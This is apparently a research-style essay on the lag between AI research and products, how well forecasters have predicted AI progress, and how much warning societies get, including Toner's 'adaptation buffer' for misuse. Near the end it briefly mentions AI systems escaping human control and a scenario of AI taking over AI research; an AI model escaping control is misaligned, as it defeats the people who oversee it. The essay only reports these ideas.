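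Checking who wrote a paper lets a reader estimate its chance of being put to use more accurately than the average rate alone. In the study of 101 articles, those with an author from industry were about ten times as likely to lead to tests on people. Something similar may hold in AI. InstructGPT came from a company that was already selling the model it improved, so its chance of reaching customers was always higher than 1%. Barnett's list of 36 innovations behind two open-weight models has the same gap as the medical histories, because it started from models that worked and left out the ideas that nobody kept.

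Some of the successful treatments may not have been good ones. Among Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues' treatments, those that later studies contradicted or found weaker than first claimed had taken a median of 44 years to become famous, compared with 17 for the rest. Vitamin E and oestrogen, for example, had been available for decades before studies in the 1990s claimed implausibly large benefits for them. The 24-year average therefore includes the time it took people to believe false or exaggerated claims.

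### Choosing the first paper afterwards

Measuring a lag by working backwards from a product means choosing which paper to count as its start, and that choice is made already knowing the outcome. In his hindsight experiment with the British and the Gurkhas, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff also asked volunteers how relevant each fact in the passage was to the outcome. *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) reports that their answers changed with the outcome they had been told. Knowing who won made some facts look like causes and others like background, and people were largely unaware of the effect.

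A careful reader of the 1990 mouse experiment could easily have expected vaccines to be made from DNA rather than mRNA, although the experiment now looks like the obvious beginning of mRNA vaccines. The researchers injected both, and DNA worked as well and is much more stable. Many scientists spent the following years on DNA vaccines, but in 2020 no country had yet approved one for people.

Some papers attract so little attention at first that hardly anyone would have picked them. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched 22 million papers for ones that other researchers ignored for years and then suddenly began to cite. They measured this by drawing a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and adding up how far it fell short of the line:

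B = Σ (line − citations that year) / max(1, citations that year)

The sum runs from the year of publication to the year in which the paper received the most citations. A paper whose citations rise in a straight line between those years scores zero. One that gets no citations for 50 years and then 50 in the next year scores 1,225. Ke and colleagues found no sharp boundary between ordinary papers and those recognized late, and concluded that long delays were not exceptional.

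Many of the papers that were overlooked longest drew attention when another field needed them. A 1958 paper on making graphite oxide became popular about half a century later, after physicists had isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and chemists wanted a cheap way to produce it. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to points had a similar revival. It describes the method now called principal component analysis, which was tedious by hand until computers made it easy.

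Citations are an imperfect measure of attention, because people stop citing a method once it is in the textbooks and may cite the original again out of historical interest. But in both cases it took a later development to make the old result useful, and readers could not have learned from the paper itself when that would happen.

### Are lags getting shorter?

Several studies suggest that delays between invention and use are getting shorter. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, reports that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. Mansfield repeated an earlier survey of manufacturers for products introduced between 1986 and 1994, and AcaWiki's *Academic research and industrial innovation*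 summarises the result as a significant decrease in the lag between research and product.

Inventions can seem to be reaching the market faster when they aren't, because recent inventions with long lags aren't on sale yet and get left out of the average. Suppose that a third of successful inventions have always taken 5 years to reach the market, a third 15 and a third 25, for an average of 15. In 2026, a researcher who looks at inventions from 1996 will find all three kinds on sale and calculate the correct average. For inventions from 2016, only the 5-year kind will be on sale, so the average will seem to have fallen to 5 years. Studies that group inventions by discovery date have to correct for this.

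Mansfield's comparison avoids the problem by starting from products and looking back the same 15 years in both periods. But if academics publish more every year, products can draw on more new findings, and the average lag will shrink even if no particular finding reaches the market faster. That would matter a great deal in a field growing as quickly as AI.

In medicine, development seems to have sped up only modestly where researchers measured the same interval twice. Morris and colleagues list two studies of American drugs by the same author. The average time from the start of clinical testing to approval was 8.2 years in the 1991 study and 7.5 in the 2003 study. For cancer, *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* looked at 22 treatments that entered German guidelines between 2022 and 2024. They took about nine years on average from the first trial in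 people to a recommendation. Trials took up most of that time, since guideline writers needed only 1.7 years after publication when a treatment had passed a large final-stage trial.

### What changes when the product is software

Software avoids several of the delays in these histories, so there is good reason to expect a shorter lag between a working model and a widely used product. A drug company has to run trials and build a production line, while OpenAI could release ChatGPT without anyone's approval, and each additional user needed only some computing time, not a new factory. People already had the browsers and internet connections they needed to use it. A company can also add a new model to a product that millions of people already have open, without waiting for each customer to decide to buy something.

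The roboticist Rodney Brooks estimates that new research ideas take ten to twenty years, and sometimes much longer, to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. After that, major variations on the same idea often arrive every six months or so. A lag measured from InstructGPT starts in the middle of this faster period and will be short. But the first computational models of neurons, the ancestors of today's neural networks, date from 1943, and a lag measured from then is longer than Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues would have considered typical. Brooks thinks forecasters go wrong by jumping between these time scales.

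A method that needs no factory can also spread slowly if it is hard to use. New statistical techniques are close to pure software, but one study in Morris and colleagues' review found that papers introducing them to medical researchers took four to six years to collect 25 citations. An article that explained a technique clearly could collect 500 in the same time. Part of that difference is habit, since people like to cite the explanation they learned from. Still, ChatGPT's success also owed a lot to making an existing method easier to use.

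AI may resemble the electric motor most in how long it takes to affect the whole economy. A business can subscribe to a chatbot in an afternoon and use it to write the same reports a little faster, much as factory owners attached one big motor to the old shaft. To get more from it, the business may have to change who does which job, put its records in a form the AI can read and decide who answers for mistakes. Software doesn't speed up those decisions unless AI becomes able to do the reorganising itself, so people may get more warning of AI's effects on the economy than of its first products. New companies may adapt faster because they have no existing setup to reorganise. In David's account, new plants used electricity best.

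## How well forecasters have anticipated AI releases

Average lags in other industries can't predict when a particular AI advance will arrive, but some people have forecast AI progress directly, with numbers and dates, and enough of those dates have passed to check the results. Since 2021, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve, and their largest errors were in mathematics. There are exceptions, and some scorecards understate the forecasters' accuracy.

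### The 2021 benchmark contest

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, held a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Two of its six questions asked what the best language model would score on MATH and MMLU in June 2022. Ajeya Cotra compared the superforecasters' answers with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
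| MATH | About 7% | About 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

The superforecasters had considered a score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress, and wrote that the top of his range for 2025 might not have reached 50%. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset," which introduced the benchmark, had given forecasters reason to be cautious, because it found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and suggested that better algorithms would be necessary.

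The whole jump on MATH came from Google's paper on its Minerva model, which appeared a day before the deadline. Until then, the best published score was about 7%, although the Minerva paper mentions an unpublished result of about 20%. The MMLU forecast was only 11 points too low, but the superforecasters had also considered the actual score of 68% very unlikely.

Steinhardt did much better the next time. In mid-2022 he predicted AI scores for July 2023, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Two questions are too few to show that he had become a good forecaster, but he was evidently no longer underestimating progress by a wide margin.

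### Nine milestones out of nine

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do things such as fold laundry or write a high-school history essay. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which asked about the same 32 milestones. For each milestone, he used the median of the years by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of reaching it.

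The 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 did well. By Alexander's count, they predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been confident that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by the time of his count, and it had not. They expected AI to write the history essay in 2023, and Alexander agreed that it did.

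AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Judges later decided that AI had reached nine of the milestones, all sooner than the new panel's median date. AI had reached three of them before the survey. A program called Pluribus had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but the panel didn't expect AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. By 2021, AI could classify unfamiliar objects and write simple sorting programs, but the panel expected both in 2025. ChatGPT then reached five more milestones within about three months, though the panel had put them four to ten years away.

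Alexander graded the forecasts before 2024, the panel's earliest median date for any milestone, so all nine milestones reached by then were bound to be early. The panel's stated probabilities provide a fairer test. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. If those probabilities had been right, at most about three of the 32 milestones should ever have arrived so early. ChatGPT was responsible for several of the eight, so they were not separate mistakes, but they do suggest overconfidence.

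Some survey respondents gave future dates for things AI had already done. They may have assumed that a survey about the future would not list past achievements. Alexander doubts that this explains much, because respondents gave similar dates for milestones that AI had not yet reached but ChatGPT was about to.

### A respectable distance from today

Alexander suggests that many respondents had no real model of AI progress and picked a number of years that sounded sensible. He compares this with Platt's Law, which says that people always expect transformative AI about 30 years after the date of the forecast. Thirty years is near enough to be interesting, but far enough that nobody will ask which current research could lead to it. For easier tasks, six years might sound equally reasonable, whether someone asks in 2016 or 2022.

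We can measure the habit by how far a predicted date moves between surveys:

drift = (new date − old date) / years between surveys

A forecaster who keeps predicting the same date has a drift of 0, and one who always says "in six years" has a drift of 1. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later, a drift of 0.5. This would explain why the first panel's forecasts looked so much better than the second's. Both panels put moderately difficult tasks five to ten years away, which was about right in 2016. By 2022, AI could already do some of those tasks and was months from doing others.

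Other evidence also suggests that respondents were partly guessing. The order in which the 2022 panel expected AI to reach the milestones barely correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2). Answers also depended heavily on wording. In 2016, researchers' median forecast was 2061 for machines that could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for machines that could do every *occupation*.

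But some predicted dates moved a long way in the opposite direction. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals came 29 years closer, and the date for matching the best competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, came 24 years closer. Respondents who only picked a sensible number of years into the future would not have changed their answers this much.

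Researchers revised their forecasts again after ChatGPT's release. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. The forecast dates for the 32 milestones repeated from the 2022 survey moved one year earlier on average, although 11 moved later. The aggregate date for machines that could do every task moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Forecasts still depended on how the question was worded. Researchers asked to name a year for a 50% chance put these machines 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put them 34 years away.

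### Theorems, expected in 2037

AI reached the theorem milestone in 2026. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* dates the change to around mid-May, when it became clear that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), by December AI had solved or heavily helped to solve dozens of open problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis.

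| Survey | Theorems for top journals | A problem like the Millennium Prize problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2066 | |
| 2022 | 2037 | |
| 2023 | 2045 | 2050 |
| 2024 | | About 2054 |
| What happened | About May 2026 | September 2026 |

More than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey in December 2024 on when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Their median date was 30 years away, exactly in line with Platt's Law (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, 21 months later. The 2023 figures come from averaging whole probability curves rather than taking the median respondent, so the change from 2037 to 2045 doesn't show that researchers became more pessimistic.

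Forecasters who took part in a standing panel did only slightly better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and government. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Opinions varied widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or higher and a quarter put it at 30% or lower. Even an expert who was confident about 2040 could have been surprised by such a result in 2026, since the panel's median forecast for 2027 was only 10%.

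Benjamin Todd, a panel member who writes about AI timelines, had put the chance at 7% by December 2027, which makes the result 3.8 bits of surprise. He had thought that AI might solve hard problems with known answers well before it had original ideas, but the gap was short. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who foresaw the progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

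### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Surveys like AI Impacts' take people a few minutes per question and don't reward them for being right. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more demanding exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other dangers. Participants made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams and revised them, and they could win prizes for accuracy and for good explanations (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They made their last changes on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

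By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. The table adds the surprise in bits.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% (3.4 bits) | 21.4% (2.2 bits) |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% (3.8 bits) | 25% (2.0 bits) |
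| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% (2.3 bits) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% (5.4 bits) | 8.6% (3.5 bits) |

The superforecasters averaged 3.7 bits of surprise across the four tests, and the experts averaged 2.2. The four misses are not independent, because a better language model tends to improve on all four tests at once. Still, both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were more surprised despite their better general record in forecasting.

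Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about some new technologies. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Both also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

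Neither group's typical member beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it didn't beat the rule either. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, which made the rule more accurate. The rule would have been less useful for forecasting scores on the MATH benchmark in early 2022, when published scores had hardly moved since the benchmark appeared.

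Discussion didn't always improve the forecasts. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in a comment on Cotra's essay that the experts' forecasts for the cost of the largest AI training runs started well above the superforecasters' and then came down. One argument for low figures was that costs had stayed near $10 million for several years. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, suspected that superforecasters tend to defer to each other.

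Even forecasters with excellent records gave inconsistent answers about the distant future. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that "transformative AI", defined as yearly world economic growth above 15%, would arrive by 2070. Asked about the same growth by 2100, without the label, they gave 3%. The chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070, so the label must have affected some of their answers.

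AI may be a harder subject than most. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site, of which 56 were about AI. It compared the site's combined forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that something will happen again from how often it has happened so far:

P(next time) = (times it happened + 1) / (opportunities + 2)

Metaculus forecasts beat the rule by 1.25 points across all questions but by only 0.88 on those about AI. The AI questions may have been harder, or the site's users may have known less about them.

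### People who expected fast progress

Forecasters who already believed in rapid progress have predicted benchmark results more accurately. In late 2024 and early 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers what AI would achieve by the end of 2025 and received 421 responses. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the respondents were far from typical. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, compared their median forecasts with the results.

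| Measure | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
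| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters were very close on two benchmarks and too optimistic on one. Their worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench. Some respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high Cybench scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Others expected the test to be hard and didn't assume the existing trend would continue.

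The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, and two errors of similar size can account for it. The survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true combined figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion, 1.36 times as much. Forecasters then predicted growth of 3.4 times from the figure they had, but revenue really grew 4.75 times, which is 1.40 times as much growth. Multiplying the errors gives

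1.36 × 1.40 ≈ 1.9

Even enthusiasts underestimated how fast the money in AI would grow, partly because they started with outdated information. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about technology, possibly because they spend so much time thinking about AI themselves.

### Two forecasters who were too slow in 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey, so her January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year was not a beginner's. In March, explaining why it already looked much too conservative, Cotra worked out what different past trends would have implied. If the horizon starts at 5 hours and doubles every d months, then after a year it is

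5 × 2^(12/d) hours

| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| 2024–2025 | About 4 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra relied mostly on the first row, with two doublings a year as a rule of thumb, and added a little in case progress had sped up. She also counted from January, although the model with the 5-hour horizon came out in November, so her forecast left out more than a month of progress.

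Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR's tests included 19 tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once in about six tries. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, higher than any of the three trends. METR may not be able to confirm that guess because it has so few tasks of that length.

In October 2026, Todd similarly found that, among several groups, superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd had written in a March 2025 article that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, and some readers said it repeated company hype. But several of the article's projections for 2026 turned out too low.

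| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
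| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two rows were higher than most other panel members' forecasts. But the AI Digest's respondents, who answered several months earlier, had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 40% a year before Todd expected them to reach 32%.

Todd's comparison has the same weakness as the grading of the 2022 survey. It was made in October, when forecasts for December could already have proved too low but almost none could have proved too high. This matters for a total score, though little for FrontierMath, where the error was very large. Todd's own December revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may still turn out too high.

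### Forecasts that were too fast

The best-known aggressive forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. Two of its writers checked its predictions for 2025 in February 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, measured

pace = time the scenario allowed for the progress / time it really took

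They found an overall pace of about 0.65, which they raised to about 0.75 in July after more data came in. An event that the scenario placed two years after publication would take just over three years at a pace of 0.65, or two years and eight months at 0.75.

Accuracy varied widely between the predictions behind this average. The scenario predicted that SWE-bench scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. For time horizons, the pace is 0.66 when compared with the team's published graph and 1.04 when compared with its model, because the graph mistakenly showed a faster curve than the model implied. The overall figure also depends on how one combines the predictions. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 0.75 in February.

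These results are good evidence that people can overestimate AI progress, but they don't show that *AI 2027* was badly wrong. *AI 2027* described the course of events its writers thought most likely, and their median dates were later than the scenario's. A reader who expected everything to happen on the scenario's schedule would have been too early, but probably closer than one who dismissed the schedule as absurd.

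Leaders of AI companies were also too optimistic, according to Todd, but only slightly. What they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. They have an interest in sounding optimistic, and they also see models before anyone else, so it is hard to say why their record is fairly good. Most forecasters correctly expected AI not to have large effects on employment or economic output yet.

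Predictions about society have been less accurate than predictions about technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 essay imagining the next five years. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, step-by-step reasoning and AI agents. He also predicted a much larger surge of AI propaganda than occurred, and an internet split into separate ideological systems, which didn't happen. *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, but DeepSeek and Moonshot still compete.

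### Making a better forecast

A forecaster should first find out what the best models can do now. Some of the researchers surveyed in 2022 predicted future dates for things AI had already done, and the AI Digest's respondents based their revenue forecasts on a figure that was several months old. Academic papers are a poor way to catch up because the models they cover are often outdated. Checking recent model announcements and benchmark results takes about an hour, and may improve a one-year forecast more than a theory of AI progress would.

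The next step is to extend the recent trend as well as the long-run one. Todd, like Cotra, gave too much weight to the slower trend, often choosing a figure halfway between the two. This mistake is easier to see in hindsight, since forecasters who expected quick progress on SWE-bench were wrong and no trend would have predicted Minerva. A range that covers every plausible trend would be safer. Cotra gave only a 20% chance to a horizon above 40 hours, although two of the three trends in the table predict a longer one.

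Forecasters can also underestimate progress by assuming that benchmark scores rise in a straight line. Todd had not fully appreciated that an improvement from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Scores often follow an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of a correct answer, p / (1 − p), grow by a constant factor. If the odds double at each step, a score of 2% becomes 4%, 8%, 14%, 25% and then 40%. Someone who saw the first step and kept adding two points would expect 12% instead of 40%.

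Forecasts of ability, release and adoption should be kept separate, because each can be wrong for different reasons. AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory tries. A respondent could therefore have dated every milestone correctly without expecting ChatGPT to gain a million users in five days. Some of the AI Digest's respondents mixed up ability and disclosure when they lowered their Cybench forecasts because companies might hide high scores.

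The three estimates multiply:

P(widely used) = P(able) × P(released, if able) × P(widely used, if released)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that a model will be able to do a job by next December, a 70% chance that, if so, its developer will have released it by then, and a 50% chance that, if it is released, many people will be using it by that date. The chance of wide use is the product of the three, or about 32%. If the developer has the model by then but keeps it for its own staff, the forecaster can see that the first estimate was sound and only the second needs review.

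## How much warning published research gives

A forecast is only useful to people who still have time to act on it. Warning time is the interval between the first credible public sign of a capability and its first serious effects. People use up part of it before they notice the sign, and more while they decide what to do and do it:

usable warning = warning time − time to notice − time to decide and act

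Suppose a university wanted new exam rules in place before students could get a chatbot to write their essays. The university needs three months to notice relevant research and another twelve to agree on the rules and introduce them. If the serious effects began with ChatGPT's release, how much usable warning the university had depends on which publication counts as the first credible sign.

| First credible sign | Warning time | Usable warning |
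|---|---|---|
| Transformer paper, June 2017 | 65 months | 50 months |
| GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | 30 months | 15 months |
| InstructGPT, January 2022 | 10 months | −5 months |

The university finishes either with four years to spare or five months too late. A faster committee would improve all three results equally, but the 55-month difference between the first and last rows is due entirely to the choice of sign.

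The transformer paper reported tests on translation and grammar, which gave no one a good reason to rewrite exam rules. GPT-3 could already write passable prose when its paper appeared in May 2020, so that date seems the fairest starting point for a university worried about essays. A company worried about a rival's chatbot had more reason to start from InstructGPT, which showed that cheap tuning could make a model do what people asked. Investors, who had money at stake, took 32 days to react to DeepSeek's published training cost, so allowing others three months to notice a paper may be too little.

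### Flagging the right papers

An organisation could save time by watching new research systematically. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 papers will matter (histories that start from successful products leave out the other 990). A filter catches 80% of the important papers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

true alarms = 0.80 × 10 = 8

false alarms = 0.05 × 990 ≈ 50

Suppose ten of every 1,000 AI papers are important, and a filter flags eight of those ten along with one in twenty of the unimportant papers. Only about one flagged paper in seven is important, because there are 99 times as many unimportant papers. The filter still helps, since it leaves about 58 papers to read instead of 1,000. But it misses two of the important ones, and for anyone looking out for chatbots, the transformer paper could easily have been one of them.

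A second check with the same error rates would leave 6.4 true alarms and 2.5 false ones on average, so about 72% of the remaining alarms would be true. But the two checks together would miss more than a third of the important papers. They would also do worse if they made the same mistakes, which is likely when they look for the same things. Waiting a year to see which papers other researchers cite would improve accuracy too, but less than a year passed between InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

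In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a programme called FUSE (Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition) that tried to automate the monitoring of published research. IARPA paid several teams to write software that would read huge numbers of papers and patents, pick out emerging technical ideas and show an analyst the evidence for each choice.

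A team led by Kathleen McKeown of Columbia University tried to predict which technical terms would become prominent, using 3.8 million full-text articles. The team reported in 2016 that the text of the articles was a better guide than details such as their authors and citations, and that combining the two worked best. Using the text could save time, because it is complete on the day a paper appears, while citations take years to accumulate. But the software predicted only what scientists would write about. A term can appear often in journals for years without leading to a product, so a forecast of its popularity doesn't show when a product will come.

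### Smoke without an alarm

People can also see a sign and do nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (October 2017) makes this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. It starts from a 1968 experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, and students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

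Yudkowsky argues that people judge whether there is an emergency by watching one another, while everyone tries to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it gets people to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for going. He predicted that no event before AGI itself would make people feel as free to act on AI.

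One of his reasons is that people can always explain away an impressive result. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but they also learned that chess was easier for a machine than they had thought. Another reason is that even inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one.

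Those examples are hand-picked, as Yudkowsky partly concedes, and leave out the many people who correctly said an invention was decades away. He argues that people make the same prediction whether the invention is near or far off. He also describes asking a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. They fell silent, and eventually two gave hesitant answers. That fits the survey evidence that many researchers pick a respectable number of years without basing it on any model of progress.

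A commenter on the essay pointed out that even a perfect forecaster may be unable to give any warning. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect another 20 rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. If AGI depends on a few unpredictable insights, it could arrive with as little warning. Many AI abilities have been easier to anticipate, because measures such as time horizons rose for years before the results became useful.

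ChatGPT was the first serious test of Yudkowsky's prediction. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, an essay written after ChatGPT's release, says he seems to have been wrong in at least one key respect, because people who had ignored AI could suddenly feel where it was heading and strong policies became much easier to propose. The essay also says he was partly right, because experts still disagreed about whether advanced AI might arrive soon.

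ChatGPT served much of the purpose of a fire alarm by making it respectable to worry about AI. But people who waited for such an alarm had no warning of ChatGPT itself. They then had about three and a half years' warning of the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026, and those still surprised most experts. So ChatGPT seems to have changed what people were willing to discuss more than what they expected to happen.

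Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay proposed asking AI researchers in advance what would alarm them, so that they would find it harder to dismiss later. Someone else observed that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, which suggests that institutions should rehearse what they will do when a particular result appears.

The AI researcher Oren Etzioni proposed watching for "canaries", achievements that would show advanced AI was getting close. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, replying to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, objected that canaries help only if they appear well before AGI. The university in the example would need at least 15 months of warning.

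### Does slow adoption give people time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are less worried about missing the first sign. They argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI changes society only once people use it. Organisations take years to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so the serious effects should come well after the first demonstrations.

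The history of the electric motor supports the view that organisations adopt new technologies slowly. ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, but this is weaker evidence against that view than it may seem, because trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital around one.

Their argument works less well for deliberate misuse. A criminal can try a new tool without a committee's approval, so harm can arrive quickly even if most organisations adopt AI slowly. Slow adoption then adds to the problem because it increases the time defenders need. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a comparison between a ransomware gang, which can change tactics in a week, and a hospital, which can't.

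### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, offers a way to think about misuse that doesn't rely on slow adoption. She starts from two trends in cost. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper very quickly. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

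A government that wants to keep a particular AI capability away from criminals has to watch more and more people over time. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion.

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous ability first appearing in frontier models and models with that ability becoming widely available. During that time, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For example, operators of power grids and hospitals can improve their security, and health authorities can stockpile protective equipment. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and researchers can extend it by forecasting the ability sooner, so that preparation starts earlier.

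Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) for reducing the harm an AI ability causes at a given level of spread. They argued that controlling which systems people build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. Somebody could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, the way one added sentence quadrupled an old model's arithmetic score. Several new threats could also arrive at once. Toner is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have never dealt with machines smarter than themselves.

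### How long is the buffer now?

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough measure of how much warning people get. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on a broad index. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in December, came out 64 days after the closed model it matched. The lag depends partly on when it is measured. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight release.

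Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months overall since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag for cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute also measured the cybersecurity lag in the summer, using its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare.

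| What the researchers compared | Lag |
|---|---|
| Overall ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out (Raschka) | 64 days |
| Overall ability, the same model on 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Overall ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, open-weight models from January–September 2025 (AISI) | 6–10 months |
| Cybersecurity, open-weight models from mid-2026 (AISI) | 4–7 months |
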